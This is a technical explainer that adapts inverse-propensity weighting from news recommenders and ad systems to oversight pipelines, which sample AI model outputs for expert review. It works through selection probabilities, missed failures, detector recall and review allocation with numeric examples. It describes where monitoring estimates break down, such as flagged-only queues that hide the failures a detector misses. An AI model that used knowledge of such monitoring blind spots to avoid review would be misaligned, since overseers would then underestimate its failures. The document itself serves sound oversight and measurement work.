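# Recording selection probabilities in AI oversight: what recommender and ad systems teach

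## Why a log must say how likely each choice was

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. Companies that recommend news or place advertisements use it to compare candidate systems without trying each one on live users. Its simplest methods depend on knowing how likely the system was to make each choice, and the system has to record that probability when it makes the decision.

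People who oversee AI models have a related problem. Experts can read only a small share of what a widely used model writes, so software picks which outputs they see. Estimating the model's overall failure rate from those outputs requires knowing how the software picked them.

### Feedback on one article only

A news site puts one article at the top of its page each time a reader arrives, and the reader clicks on it or doesn't. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports that, for each visit, Yahoo!'s front page stored information about the user, the displayed article, and whether the user clicked. The log did not record how the same user would have responded to any other article. Researchers call such records logged bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, whose payout a gambler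 learns only by playing it.

In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) identify two faults in data of this kind. However large the log is, it is incomplete, because it lacks feedback on the choices the old system didn't make, and biased, because it over-represents the choices that system favoured.

The bias can be large. Suppose 10,000 readers visit a site, and half of them follow sport. A sports story would draw clicks from 10% of the followers and 2% of the others, so showing it to everyone would produce a click rate of 6%. The site shows the story to followers with probability 0.9 and to the others with probability 0.1. The log will then contain about 4,500 followers who saw it, with 450 clicks, and about 500 others, with 10 clicks. Dividing 460 clicks by 5,000 showings gives 9.2%, about one and a half times the true rate of 6%.

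We can correct for this by counting each click as 1/p clicks, where p is the probability of showing that reader that story. The followers' 450 clicks become 450/0.9 = 500, and the others' 10 clicks become 10/0.1 = 100. The total is 600 clicks from 10,000 readers, or 6%.

### The record and the estimator

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that makes choices like these for other applications and logs them. It stores each interaction as a tuple (x, a, r, p):

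- x is the context, meaning whatever the system knew when it chose, such as the reader's location and browsing history.
- a is the action, here the article shown.
- r is the reward, here 1 for a click and 0 for none.
- p is the probability with which the system chose a, given x.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given context. The logging policy is the one that made the recorded choices, and its propensity, p, is the probability with which it chose the recorded action.

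The logging policy must choose partly at random for p to be anything other than 0 or 1. The simplest such policy in the Decision Service, EpsilonGreedy, picks uniformly at random among all the actions a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise follows a default. On the MSN homepage that fraction was 33%. With ten candidate articles, the default article would have a propensity of 0.67 + 0.033 = 0.703. Each of the other nine would have a propensity of 0.033, so a click on one of them would count as about 30 clicks.

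Now take a new policy π that has never run. The estimate of its average reward from N records is

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(x) = a} · r/p

The indicator 1{π(x) = a} equals 1 when the new policy would have made the same choice as the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. So the formula keeps the records on which the two policies agree and counts each as 1/p records. This is inverse probability weighting, which the recommender literature usually calls inverse propensity scoring. (If the new policy is itself random, its own probability of choosing a takes the indicator's place.)

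The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes one line. Fix a context x. Write μ(a|x) for the logging policy's probability of choosing a, and r̄(x, a) for the average reward of a in that context. Averaged over the logging policy's random choice, one term of the sum equals

Σₐ μ(a|x) · 1{π(x) = a} · r̄(x, a) / μ(a|x) = r̄(x, π(x))

The logging system chooses the action with probability p, and the estimate divides the action's reward by p, so the two cancel. This leaves the average reward of the action that π would have chosen. Averaging over contexts then gives the value of π. The argument needs the correct p but no model of what readers like.

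Agarwal and colleagues explain "unbiased" as converging to the true reward as N grows without limit, but strictly that property is called consistency. An estimator is unbiased if, at any N, its errors would average to zero if the random choices were repeated many times, though a single estimate can still be far off.

The cancellation works only when μ(π(x)|x) is above zero. This condition is called support, and it requires the logging policy to give an action a probability above zero wherever the new policy does (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*). If the news site had never shown the sports story to readers who don't follow sport, the formula would return 500/10,000 = 5%, with no sign that half the audience had contributed nothing. The log would look the same whether those readers would have clicked at a rate of 0% or 50%. Swaminathan and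 Joachims point out that without full support, there are cases in which learning from the log stays suboptimal even with infinite data.

A tiny probability satisfies the condition but makes the estimate noisy. Yan's *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* describes an item that the old system recommended with probability 0.001 and that got one click. If the new system would recommend it with probability 0.1, that click counts as 100 clicks in the estimate.

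### How well it works in practice

Two comparisons with live traffic support the theory. Li and colleagues used logs in which Yahoo! had chosen articles uniformly at random, and found that their offline estimates agreed well with the results of running the same algorithms on real visitors. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports a test on an advertising system. A setting called the mainline reserve controls which ads get the prominent positions on the page. The experimenters randomised the reserves, used the resulting logs to estimate the effects of lower reserves, and then cut the reserves by about 18% on a second share of traffic. The estimates closely matched the measurements. The randomisation caused a small but statistically significant rise in the number of prominent ads per page.

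In return, researchers can use one log to score any policy with support, including policies that nobody had thought of when the data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation in which evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 conventional A/B tests, which run each policy live on its own slice of users.

*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that propensities in modern ad platforms are typically "neither logged nor well-defined". An ad reaches a user after passing through several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules, and no single step's probability describes the final result. The paper instead uses a model that predicts clicks, trained with extra weight on the kinds of impression that the candidate policies would produce. The model's predictions are least reliable for impressions that the old system rarely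 or never produced, so the paper derives a rule for sending candidate policies that would produce them to a live test. An oversight system that adds many stages without recording probabilities may also be unable to recover them later. Oversight does start with an advantage, because its basic choice is only whether to review an output.

### The survey statisticians' version

The weighting is older than recommender systems, and older than most computing. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit Hansen and Hurwitz (1943) with a version for samples drawn with replacement, in which the same unit can come up twice. The standard form comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. A statistician who wants the total of some quantity Y over a population, and who has drawn unit i with probability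 πᵢ, computes

Ŷ = Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ

over the units in the sample. (Here πᵢ is a probability, not a policy.) As de Waal and Scholtus put it, the importance of the result was that it permitted unbiased estimation from samples with unequal probabilities, provided that those probabilities are known and not zero. "Known" is the logging requirement and "not zero" is support, decades before anyone had a click log.

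Dudík and colleagues trace the recommender estimator to the 1952 paper. It reached recommender systems partly through causal inference, the study of what treatments do. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits Rosenbaum with introducing it to that field in 1987. The survey version is the relevant one for oversight, because a survey doesn't change the people it counts. In *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, Zhao (2026) likewise treats outcomes as fixed facts about the population, with randomness only in which units enter the sample.

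### An oversight pipeline in the same terms

An oversight pipeline is the chain from a model's output to an expert's label. In a simple one:

1. The model produces an output, such as an answer to a user or a piece of code.
2. A detector, which may be a small classifier or another language model, gives the output a score for how likely it is to be a failure. What counts as a failure depends on the pipeline: dangerous instructions, say, or an attempt to deceive the user.
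3. Software compares the score with a threshold and flags the output if the score is at or above it.
4. A selection rule assigns a probability of review, usually much higher for flagged outputs, and a random draw settles whether this output goes into the review queue.
5. An expert reads the queued output and labels it a failure or not.

The parts line up with the bandit record as follows.

| Field | News site | Oversight pipeline |
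|---|---|---|
| x, context | what the site knows about the reader | the output, its score and its flag |
| a, action | the article shown | review or no review |
| r, reward | click or no click | the expert's label, 1 for a failure |
| p, probability | chance of showing that article to that reader | chance of making that review decision |

An output's score is different from p, its probability of being reviewed. An output with a score of 0.9 might have a p of 0.2 or 1, depending on the selection rule.

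One formula can be turned into the other. To estimate how many failures the model produced, we set the new policy π to "review everything". The indicator is then 1 for every reviewed output and 0 for every unreviewed one, so the estimator becomes (1/N) times the sum of r/p over the reviewed outputs. This is Horvitz and Thompson's total divided by the size of the population. Here p is the inclusion probability, the chance that an output gets an expert label by any route. If there is only one route and one draw, and the expert labels everything in the queue, p is the review probability in step 4.

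One large difference between the two settings is that the news site's choice of article determines which outcome occurs, while a review decision usually determines only whether someone observes a fact that already exists. If the site doesn't show a story, nobody can later check whether the reader would have clicked on it. If an answer containing dangerous instructions goes unreviewed, an expert can still label it a month later, provided the operator has kept the text. Yan calls recommendation an interventional problem because the choice affects the outcome. Review is closer to what de Waal and Scholtus call "missingness by design", as in a sample survey, where the answers of units outside the sample exist but are not recorded.

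Blocking changes this. Many pipelines could use the same flag both to raise an output's chance of review and to keep it from reaching the user. An expert can still judge whether the blocked text was a failure, so counting failures among the outputs remains a survey question. But nobody observes what the user would have done with the text or asked next, just as nobody observes whether a reader would have clicked on a story that wasn't shown. Estimating the user's response from logs would require letting some flagged outputs through at random. No sensible operator would agree to that for the most dangerous kinds of output, so the support condition fails by choice for those outputs.

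### A million outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs and the detector flags 10,000 of them. The selection rule independently sends each flagged output to review with probability 0.2 and each unflagged one with probability 0.001. For simplicity, assume that the number of outputs reviewed in each group equals its expected value and that the experts' labels are correct.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
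|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Review probability | 0.2 | 0.001 | |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 990 | 2,990 |
| Failures found | 1,200 | 3 | 1,203 |
| Weight of each, 1/p | 5 | 1,000 | |
| Estimated failures | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The estimated total is 9,000 failures, a prevalence of 0.9%. The detector's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are failures, is 6,000/10,000 = 60%. Its recall, the share of failures it flags, is 6,000/9,000 = 67%.

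Someone who had the labels but not the probabilities would think the model far worse and the detector far better than they are. Of the 2,990 labelled outputs, 1,203 are failures, so the failure rate would appear to be 40%. The detector flagged all but three of those failures, so its recall would appear to be 99.8%. Both figures are too high because the pipeline labelled a much larger share of the outputs the detector had flagged than of the rest.

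The weighted figures are much less certain than they look, though. When the draws are independent, the variance formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sampling from finite populations* simplifies to a sum of (1 − p)/p over all the failures in the population. We can estimate that sum by adding up (1 − p)/p² over the failures found in the sample. Each flagged failure contributes 0.8/0.04 = 20, so the 1,200 of them contribute 24,000. Each of the three unflagged failures contributes 0.999/0.000001 = 999,000, so together they contribute 2,997,000, more than 99% of the estimated variance. Taking the square root of that variance gives a standard error of about 1,740 on the estimated total of 9,000 failures.

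If the reviewers had found two unflagged failures instead of three, the estimated total would have been 8,000 and the recall 75%. With four, the total would have been 10,000 and the recall 60%. For a count of 3, a 95% Poisson interval (the usual way to express the uncertainty of a small count) runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the flagged total is held at 6,000, this gives a range of about 600 to 8,800 missed failures, with recall falling from 91% to 41% across that range. The precision estimate is more reliable because it is based on 2,000 labels.

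A common remedy for large weights in recommender work is clipping, which Swaminathan and Joachims describe. It sets a ceiling on the weight, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Clipping would be a mistake here because it would undercount the failures that the detector missed, which are the ones an overseer most needs to count. A ceiling of 100 would cut the 3,000 unflagged failures to 300, and that change alone would raise the recall to 95%.

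Shifting some of the review from flagged to unflagged outputs works better. If the review probability is halved to 0.1 for flagged outputs and doubled to 0.002 for unflagged ones, the experts read 2,980 outputs on average, ten fewer than before. With true totals of 6,000 and 3,000, the standard error falls from about 1,740 to about 1,250.

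## The inclusion probability

The million-output example needed only two review probabilities because one rule set them and one draw applied them. In other pipelines, an output may have to pass several filters before an expert sees it, or it may be able to reach the expert by more than one route. Deciding which probability to log then takes some care.

### What it is a probability of

If S is the set of outputs that end up with expert labels by any route, the inclusion probability of output i is

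πᵢ = Pr(i ∈ S | everything the selection rule used, except the random draws)

If we reran the same day many times with the same outputs, scores, flags and rules but fresh random draws, πᵢ would be the share of reruns in which an expert labels output i.

An output's inclusion probability depends on the information we condition on, which is written after the bar. In the example, experts reviewed 2,990 of 1,000,000 outputs, so an output we know nothing about had a 0.00299 chance of review. Dividing the 1,203 failures found by 0.00299 gives about 402,000 failures, the same misleading 40% failure rate as before, because 0.00299 doesn't account for the flag that the selection rule used. Conditioning on too much is also a mistake. If we condition on the result of the draw, every reviewed output has a probability of 1, and the estimate falls to 1,203 failures.

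A selection rule may also react to what reviewers find. Suppose an operator doubles the review rate for an hour after each confirmed failure. The reruns would then have different review rates, because different draws would lead reviewers to different failures. The number to record is pᵢ, the probability at the moment of the decision, given everything that had happened by then. Dividing by pᵢ still cancels the chance of selection, so the estimated total stays unbiased.

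### Numbers that people mistake for it

Dividing by the detector's score instead of the review probability can produce a large error. If every flagged output in the example had scored 0.9, the 1,200 flagged failures would be scaled up to 1,333 rather than 6,000.

A configuration file holds the intended sampling rate, which may differ from the rate applied to a given output. Suppose the operator cuts the rate for flagged outputs from 0.2 to 0.1 at midday, with 5,000 flagged outputs before the change and 5,000 after. Experts would review 1,000 outputs from before the change and 500 from after, and find 600 failures in the first group and 300 in the second. An analyst who reads the file that evening would divide all 900 failures by 0.1 and estimate 9,000 flagged failures. Using the rate in force at each decision gives 600/0.2 + 300/0.1 = 6,000. The file also doesn't reflect what other components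 do. If one of them discards outputs in languages that the reviewers can't read, those outputs have a selection probability of zero, whatever rate the file lists.

The fraction of outputs that experts reviewed depends partly on chance. With 10,000 independent draws at 0.2, the number selected has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40, so a fraction of 0.196 or 0.204 would be unremarkable. Within a group of outputs that all had the same probability, dividing by the fraction instead of the probability is legitimate and often better. It would cut the flagged group's contribution to the variance from 24,000 to about 9,600, because it removes the error from drawing too many or too few outputs. But the analyst has to know already that the probabilities were equal. In the midday example, the day's fraction was 0.15, but no output had that probability of being selected. Dividing by 0.15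 gives the right total only because failures were equally common in the morning and the afternoon.

Analysts who lack a recorded probability sometimes fit a model to predict it. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction* (2018) describes a recommender trained on feedback that a mixture of earlier models had collected, with a neural network to model how those earlier policies behaved. Such a network may do well, but it only estimates the selection rule, and any error in the estimate carries into the weights. The developers of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine-learning library, recommend logging the propensity whenever possible. A propensity estimated afterwards needs its own field, so that nobody mistakes it for a recorded one.

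### Stages multiply

Suppose a pipeline sends a tenth of all traffic to the detector and admits a fifth of the flagged outputs to the queue, and experts finish only some of the queued outputs. The inclusion probability of a flagged output is then the product of its probabilities of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Probability for a flagged output | Where the number comes from |
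|---|---|---|
| Traffic sampling | 0.1 | the operator's sampling rule |
| Flagging | 1 | the score met the threshold |
| Queue admission | 0.2 | the selection rule |
| Completed review | 0.9 | a count of finished reviews |
| All stages | 0.018 | the product |

Each failure found this way counts as about 56 failures, compared with 5 in the simpler pipeline. This holds even if the stages aren't independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stages.

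The flagging row has a 1 because this output scored above the threshold, and a fixed detector would flag it in every rerun. The detector flags only 1% of outputs overall, but entering 0.01 here would make this output's weight a hundred times too large.

Some detectors, such as language models, may flag a text on one run and pass it on the next, and nobody knows the probability of either. The estimate doesn't need that probability as long as flagged and unflagged outputs both have some chance of review. We use 0.2 if the output was flagged and 0.001 if it wasn't, and in both cases it counts as one output on average. This fails if only flagged outputs can reach an expert. An output that the detector flags half the time then has a true inclusion probability of 0.1, but the logged probability is 0.2, so the estimate counts it as half an output on average.

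Completed review is the difficult stage because no rule sets its probability. Reviewers run out of time or skip outputs that look tedious. Suppose the 2,000 flagged outputs in the original example's queue consist of 500 long ones, with 450 failures, and 1,500 short ones, with 750 failures. Reviewers finish every short output but only 300 of the long ones, where they find 270 failures. The overall completion rate is 0.9, and weighting all 1,020 failures found by 1/(0.2 × 0.9) gives an estimate of about 5,670. This is below the true figure of 6,000 because the long outputs, which fail most often, had a completion rate of only 0.6.

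Using separate rates for long and short outputs corrects the estimate here, but only if reviewers skipped outputs solely because of length. A more reliable method is to choose a random quarter of the 200 unfinished outputs and require someone to finish reviewing them. Each of those 50 outputs has a known inclusion probability of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and a weight of 20. If 45 are failures, they add 900 to the 5,100 from the reviews that experts finished unprompted, and the total is 6,000 again.

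### Routes combine

Now suppose the operator of the original pipeline adds an audit of 1% of all outputs, which it draws independently of the existing reviews. A flagged output misses the audit with probability 0.99 and misses flag review with probability 0.8, so it misses both with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. Its inclusion probability is 1 − 0.792 = 0.208. Simply adding the two rates would give 0.21, which counts twice the cases in which both draws choose the same output. For any number of independent routes with probabilities pⱼ,

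π = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

Every flagged output that gets a label therefore has a weight of 1/0.208, or about 4.8, whichever route selected it. It would be a mistake to weight by route, counting an output from the audit as 100 and one that came only through flag review as 5. On average, a flagged output would then add 0.01 × 100 = 1 through the audit and 0.99 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.99 through flag review, so it would count as nearly two outputs. The same would happen to unflagged outputs, whose two routes have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, and the estimated total would rise from 9,000 failures to about 17,900. Each route alone gives a sound estimate, but the two estimates cover the same failures, so they can't be added.

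We need the probabilities of both routes to compute 0.208, including the route that did not select the output. If the log stores only the rate for the route that did, the analyst has to work out afterwards which other routes the output was eligible for.

The combined probability also depends on whether the draws are independent. Suppose the code draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each flagged output, sends the output to the audit if the number is below 0.01, and sends it to flag review if the number is below 0.2. Flag review then picks every flagged output that the audit picks, so the combined probability is 0.2, compared with 0.208 for independent draws. The difference is trivial at rates this low, but two routes of 0.5 each give 0.75 with independent draws and only 0.5 with a shared number.

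If both routes share an earlier stage, the inclusion probability is the probability of passing that stage times the combined probability of the two routes. For example, if a tenth of the traffic enters the pipeline, a flagged output has an inclusion probability of 0.1 × 0.208 = 0.0208.

### Queues that take the highest scores

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to sort the flagged outputs by score and send the top 2,000 to the queue each day. The workload is the same as in the example, but the selection is not random. Given the day's scores, the top 2,000 outputs have a selection probability of 1 and the other 8,000 have a probability of 0. If 1,900 of the top 2,000 are failures, the weighted estimate for the flagged group is 1,900, which omits the 4,100 failures among the other 8,000.

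An output in such a queue has no selection probability of its own, because its place depends on the other outputs' scores. An output that scores 0.83 might be selected on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Recording the average rate over a year, say 0.4 for outputs with that score, doesn't solve the problem if busy days happen because many people are trying to misuse the model. The outputs left out then differ from those selected, and weighting the selected ones by 1/0.4 won't make them represent the rest.

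The simplest fix is to reserve some places for a random draw. If the queue takes the 1,500 highest-scoring outputs and fills the remaining 500 places at random from the other 8,500 flagged outputs, each of those 8,500 has an inclusion probability of 500/8,500, or about 0.059, and a weight of 17.

A queue of fixed size can also favour high scores while giving every output with a score above zero a chance of selection. In a method called priority sampling, the code draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each output, ranks the outputs by s/u, where s is the score, and takes the top k. The threshold τ is the highest value of s/u among the outputs that were not selected. Given the values of s/u for all the other outputs, a selected output needed a u below s/τ to enter the queue. The probability of that, min(1, s/τ), is the number to divide by. Since τ depends on the whole batch, the software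 can record the probability only after the batch has closed.

### When pairs of outputs matter

The estimated total needs only each output's own probability. Its standard error may also need joint inclusion probabilities. The joint inclusion probability πᵢⱼ is the probability that outputs i and j both end up with labels, and the variance of the estimated total is

Var(Ŷ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) · YᵢYⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ)

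where Yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢᵢ = πᵢ. If the draws are independent, πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ for every pair of different outputs, and those terms vanish. That leaves the simple sum behind the earlier standard error of 1,740.

Suppose instead that the pipeline draws whole conversations with probability 0.001, and experts read every unflagged output in them. Each unflagged output still has an inclusion probability of 0.001, but two from the same conversation now have a joint inclusion probability of 0.001 rather than the 0.000001 that independent draws would give. If the 3,000 missed failures are in 300 conversations with ten failures each, each conversation contributes 10² × 0.999/0.001 = 99,900 to the variance, and the standard error on the total of 9,000 rises to about 5,480. An analyst who had only the individual probabilities would still report a standard error close to 1,740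 and couldn't detect the mistake.

Dependence between selections can also reduce the variance. If the pipeline draws exactly 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs, choosing one makes the others slightly less likely to be chosen, so πᵢⱼ falls just below 0.04. The flagged group's variance drops to about 9,600, the same gain as from dividing by the fraction reviewed. If the pipeline instead takes every thousandth output from a random starting point, neighbouring outputs can never appear together. Most joint probabilities are then zero, so no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from one such sample.

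A million outputs make about 500 billion pairs, so storing a joint probability for every pair is impractical. Instead, each record can identify the conversation or batch that the pipeline drew as a unit, and the log can name the sampling method. This is enough for the analyst to work out the joint probabilities they need.

### Probabilities that the code never computes

Some selection rules, such as Thompson sampling, make random choices without computing how likely each choice was. Thompson sampling is common in recommender systems. For every item, it keeps a probability distribution over the item's unknown click rate. It draws one value from each distribution and shows the items with the highest values. An item's propensity is the probability that its value is high enough for the item to be shown, and the program can select items without calculating it.

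Saito, Matsutani and colleagues faced this problem in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), which published a log from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. For seven days in late 2019, the site assigned each page impression at random to either Thompson sampling or a uniformly random policy, and the chosen policy filled three positions with items. To obtain the propensities, the researchers simulated the random choice many times with the parameters the policies had used during data collection, and used the results as the probability of each item at each position.

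With M repetitions, the relative error in a simulated propensity is about 1/√(Mp), where p is the true propensity and is small. For an item with a propensity of 0.001, 10,000 repetitions produce about ten hits and a relative error of 32%, and reducing the error to 1% takes ten million repetitions. An item that the site did show might even get an estimated probability of zero. Still, a simulated propensity is much better than one from a fitted model, because it comes from the actual rule and more repetitions can make it as accurate as needed. Simulation does require that someone saved the rule's parameters, which change as clicks come in.

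Saito and colleagues also released the code for both policies, so that others can rerun them. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) had earlier presented a public log from the advertising company Criteo as a test-bed. Saito and colleagues say that this log included propensities but not the code that produced them.

The ZOZOTOWN log also shows why a record has to specify which event a probability refers to. In the largest of its three campaigns, the random policy chose from 80 items. An item's probability of appearing in one particular position was therefore 1/80, but its probability of appearing anywhere on the page was 3/80. An analyst who confused the two would get weights that were wrong by a factor of three.

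In a two-stage recommender, a fast program called a candidate generator cuts a huge catalogue down to a short list, and a second model chooses from the list. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, write the logged propensity as π₀(a | A₀, x), the probability of choosing item a in context x given the list that generator A₀ produced. Items off the list had a probability of zero, so if a new generator would list items that the old one never did, the usual weighted estimate misses all the reward those items would have earned.

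Wang and colleagues propose using similar old items in place of the new ones and adding a model that predicts rewards. On synthetic and benchmark data, their estimators had less bias than methods that ignored the change of list. But the approach assumes that the new items resemble the old ones, which can't be checked from the log.

A detector acts as a candidate generator if only flagged outputs can reach the queue. Every record would then show a probability of 0.2, which would be correct given the flag. An analyst who wanted to know whether a new detector catches more failures would have no labels for outputs that only the new detector flags, which matter most for the comparison. Sampling unflagged outputs at a rate of 0.001 prevents this but adds 990 reviews.

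### Logs that are themselves samples

Storing every record can be expensive, so operators may keep only some of them. The Decision Service described by Agarwal and colleagues logs each decision when it happens and joins the reward to it later. Operators can therefore discard a record before or after the outcome is known, and the probability of keeping it may depend on the outcome. A review probability can't depend on the expert's label in this way, because the rule that selects cases for review runs before the expert labels them.

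Suppose experts label the 2,000 flagged outputs, and the operator then keeps all 1,200 failures but only a random tenth of the 800 non-failures. The log now has 1,280 records, and the detector's precision appears to be 94%. Counting each remaining non-failure ten times gives the correct figure of 60%. Weighting by the review probability leaves the estimate at 94%, because that probability is 0.2 for every record.

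Vowpal Wabbit's format for logged decisions has separate fields for the probabilities of the actions ("p") and the probability that the log dropped the event ("pdrop"). In one version of the code, the parser computes 1 − pdrop, the probability that the record survived, and attaches it to the example as a weight. To estimate a total from the surviving records, an analyst has to divide each record's value by that probability.

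Vowpal Wabbit's *DecisionServiceInteraction Struct Reference* gives the drop probability, pdrop, a default of 0. If somebody drops events from a log and forgets to fill in the field, the software treats the log as complete. That would be an easy mistake to make, since the project's public description of the format, *DSJSON*, doesn't mention pdrop.

Unreviewed outputs need the same care, even though they have no labels, because the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total number of outputs. If the operator keeps every flagged or reviewed output but only a tenth of the rest, the log shrinks from 1,000,000 records to about 110,000. Dividing the 9,000 estimated failures by 110,000 gives a failure rate of 8.2% instead of 0.9%. The operator can avoid this error by keeping a running count of all outputs separately from the log.

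### Rules for recording

1. Store the probability of each stage as well as the product. If a completion rate later turns out to be wrong, an analyst can replace that one factor and keep the others.
2. Store the probability of every route for which the output was eligible, including those that didn't select it, and note whether the routes shared a random number.
3. Write the probability down when the decision happens, or when the batch closes if it depends on the batch, and keep enough digits. A probability of 0.0004 rounded to three decimal places becomes zero.
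4. Say where the number came from: a rule, a simulation (with the number of repetitions), or an estimate made afterwards.
5. Keep the probability that the record survived in the log in a field of its own.
6. Give outputs that somebody chose by hand, or that a user reported, a distinct code in place of a probability.

The sixth rule is easy to break because software usually requires a number. Suppose users report 40 unflagged outputs and experts confirm that 25 are failures. Users chose these outputs without a random draw, so the probability of selection through user reports is unknown. If the software fills in the usual 0.001 for unflagged outputs, the 25 reports add 25,000 failures to an estimate that should be 9,000. Entering 1 causes a much smaller error, but it still counts failures that the random sample already represents. If the record instead has a code such as "user report", an analyst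 can leave the reports out of the weighted total and still study them to learn what the detector misses.

The random draw should still cover reported outputs. Each has a 0.001 chance of being drawn, and any that is drawn belongs in the estimate with a weight of 1,000. If the pipeline removes reported outputs from the draw so that reviewers don't read them twice, the random sample no longer represents them. The analyst then has to add the 25 confirmed failures separately, counting each one once.

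## How chance enters the selection

Many review rules involve no chance. Suppose the operator of the million-output pipeline has experts read every flagged output and nothing else. Each flagged output then has an inclusion probability of 1, and each unflagged output has a probability of 0. The experts read 10,000 outputs and find 6,000 failures. These probabilities are easy to log, but they don't help estimate the total number of failures, because the weighted total is still 6,000 and the log contains no information about the 3,000 failures that the detector missed. The detector's recall would appear to be 100%, whatever its true value.

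Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem at the sites that adopted the Decision Service. The recommenders already running there never experimented, so their logs couldn't be used to evaluate articles they hadn't picked.

### A floor under every output

The remedy is to give every output at least a small probability of review. In the example, this minimum is 0.001. The operator can choose any probabilities above the minimum, either raising them in one step at the threshold or varying them gradually with the score. The payments company Stripe varies them gradually when it lets through some payments that its fraud model would otherwise block. Payments with higher fraud scores are less likely to be let through.

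According to Agarwal and colleagues, the confidence interval around a weighted estimate widens in proportion to 1/√ε, where ε is the floor, the smallest probability that the logging policy gives any action. Halving the interval's width therefore requires a floor four times as high. This table shows how the floor affects the estimate of missed failures when 3,000 of 990,000 unflagged outputs are failures.

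| Floor | Reviews of unflagged outputs | Missed failures found, on average | Chance of finding none | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.3 | 74% | 5,480 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 3 | 5% | 1,730 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 30 | almost 0 | 545 |

With a floor of 0.0001, reviewers would find no missed failures on about three days out of four. On most of the other days they would find one, which would count as 10,000 in that day's estimate. The daily estimates would average 3,000, but any single one would be unreliable. A floor that low can still work for an operator who is willing to wait, since over thirty days reviewers would check 2,970 cases and find about nine missed failures.

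A filter later in the pipeline can undo the floor on selection probability. The easiest way to avoid this is a separate audit that samples from all traffic before the detector runs.

### Outputs that experts must always see

An operator may object to leaving a serious flag to chance. If the detector flags an answer as instructions for making a weapon, a 0.2 probability of review seems reckless.

The method doesn't require every output to be selected by chance. An output with a probability of 1 has a weight of 1 and adds (1 − 1)/1 = 0 to the variance. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 flagged outputs are in the serious category, and experts read all 500 and find 450 failures. They also read 1,900 of the other 9,500 flagged outputs, selected at random, and find 1,110 failures, each with a weight of 5. The estimated total is 450 + 5,550 = 6,000 failures, as before. However, the estimate can't account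 for failures among outputs that have a probability of zero.

It does require more reviews of flagged outputs, 2,400 instead of 2,000. If the operator takes the extra 400 from the 990 reviews of unflagged outputs, the floor falls to about 0.0006, and the standard error of the total rises from 1,740 to about 2,250. The serious category also contains only outputs that the detector recognised as serious. Weapon instructions that it missed are among the unflagged outputs, which experts have a chance of seeing only because of the floor.

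### How to divide the reviews

The original rule reviews flagged outputs at 200 times the rate of unflagged ones. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how to choose selection probabilities in recommender systems. They look for the logging policy that minimizes mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) when an analyst uses the log to evaluate a target policy.

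Let πₜ be the target policy's probability of an action, πₗ the logging policy's, and μ the chance that the action earns a reward. The action's contribution to the variance grows with πₜ²μ/πₗ. The logging policy should therefore give more probability to actions that the target policy would often take (the paper calls this coverage) and to actions that often earn a reward. These aims conflict when the target policy gives high probability to actions that rarely earn a reward. If the designer knows both πₜ and μ, the best compromise is to make πₗ proportional to πₜ√μ.

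Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with two items that a user would stream with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the target policy recommends the popular item 90% of the time, the best logging policy recommends it about 96% of the time. If the target policy recommends it 10% of the time, the best logging policy recommends it 25% of the time, because it recommends the two items in proportion to 0.1 × √0.9 = 0.095 and 0.9 × √0.1 = 0.285.

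A designer who knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards can't improve on uniform choice in the worst case. But uniform choice can waste a lot of data. In one of the paper's simulations, the target policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 items. A logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as uniform logging did from 100,000.

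In oversight, unlike in the paper's setting, the number of reviews is fixed because each one takes an expert's time. The same square root still applies. For a given number of reviews, the standard error of the total is lowest when each group's review probability is proportional to the square root of its failure rate. In the example, 60% of flagged outputs and 0.3% of unflagged ones are failures, so flagged outputs should be about √(0.6/0.003) ≈ 14 times as likely to be reviewed. All four rules below need about 2,990 reviews.

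| Rule | Probability, flagged | Probability, unflagged | Failures found | Standard error of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.003 | 0.003 | 27 | 1,730 |
| Lowest error | 0.037 | 0.0026 | 231 | 1,130 |
| Halved and doubled | 0.1 | 0.002 | 606 | 1,250 |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.001 | 1,203 | 1,740 |

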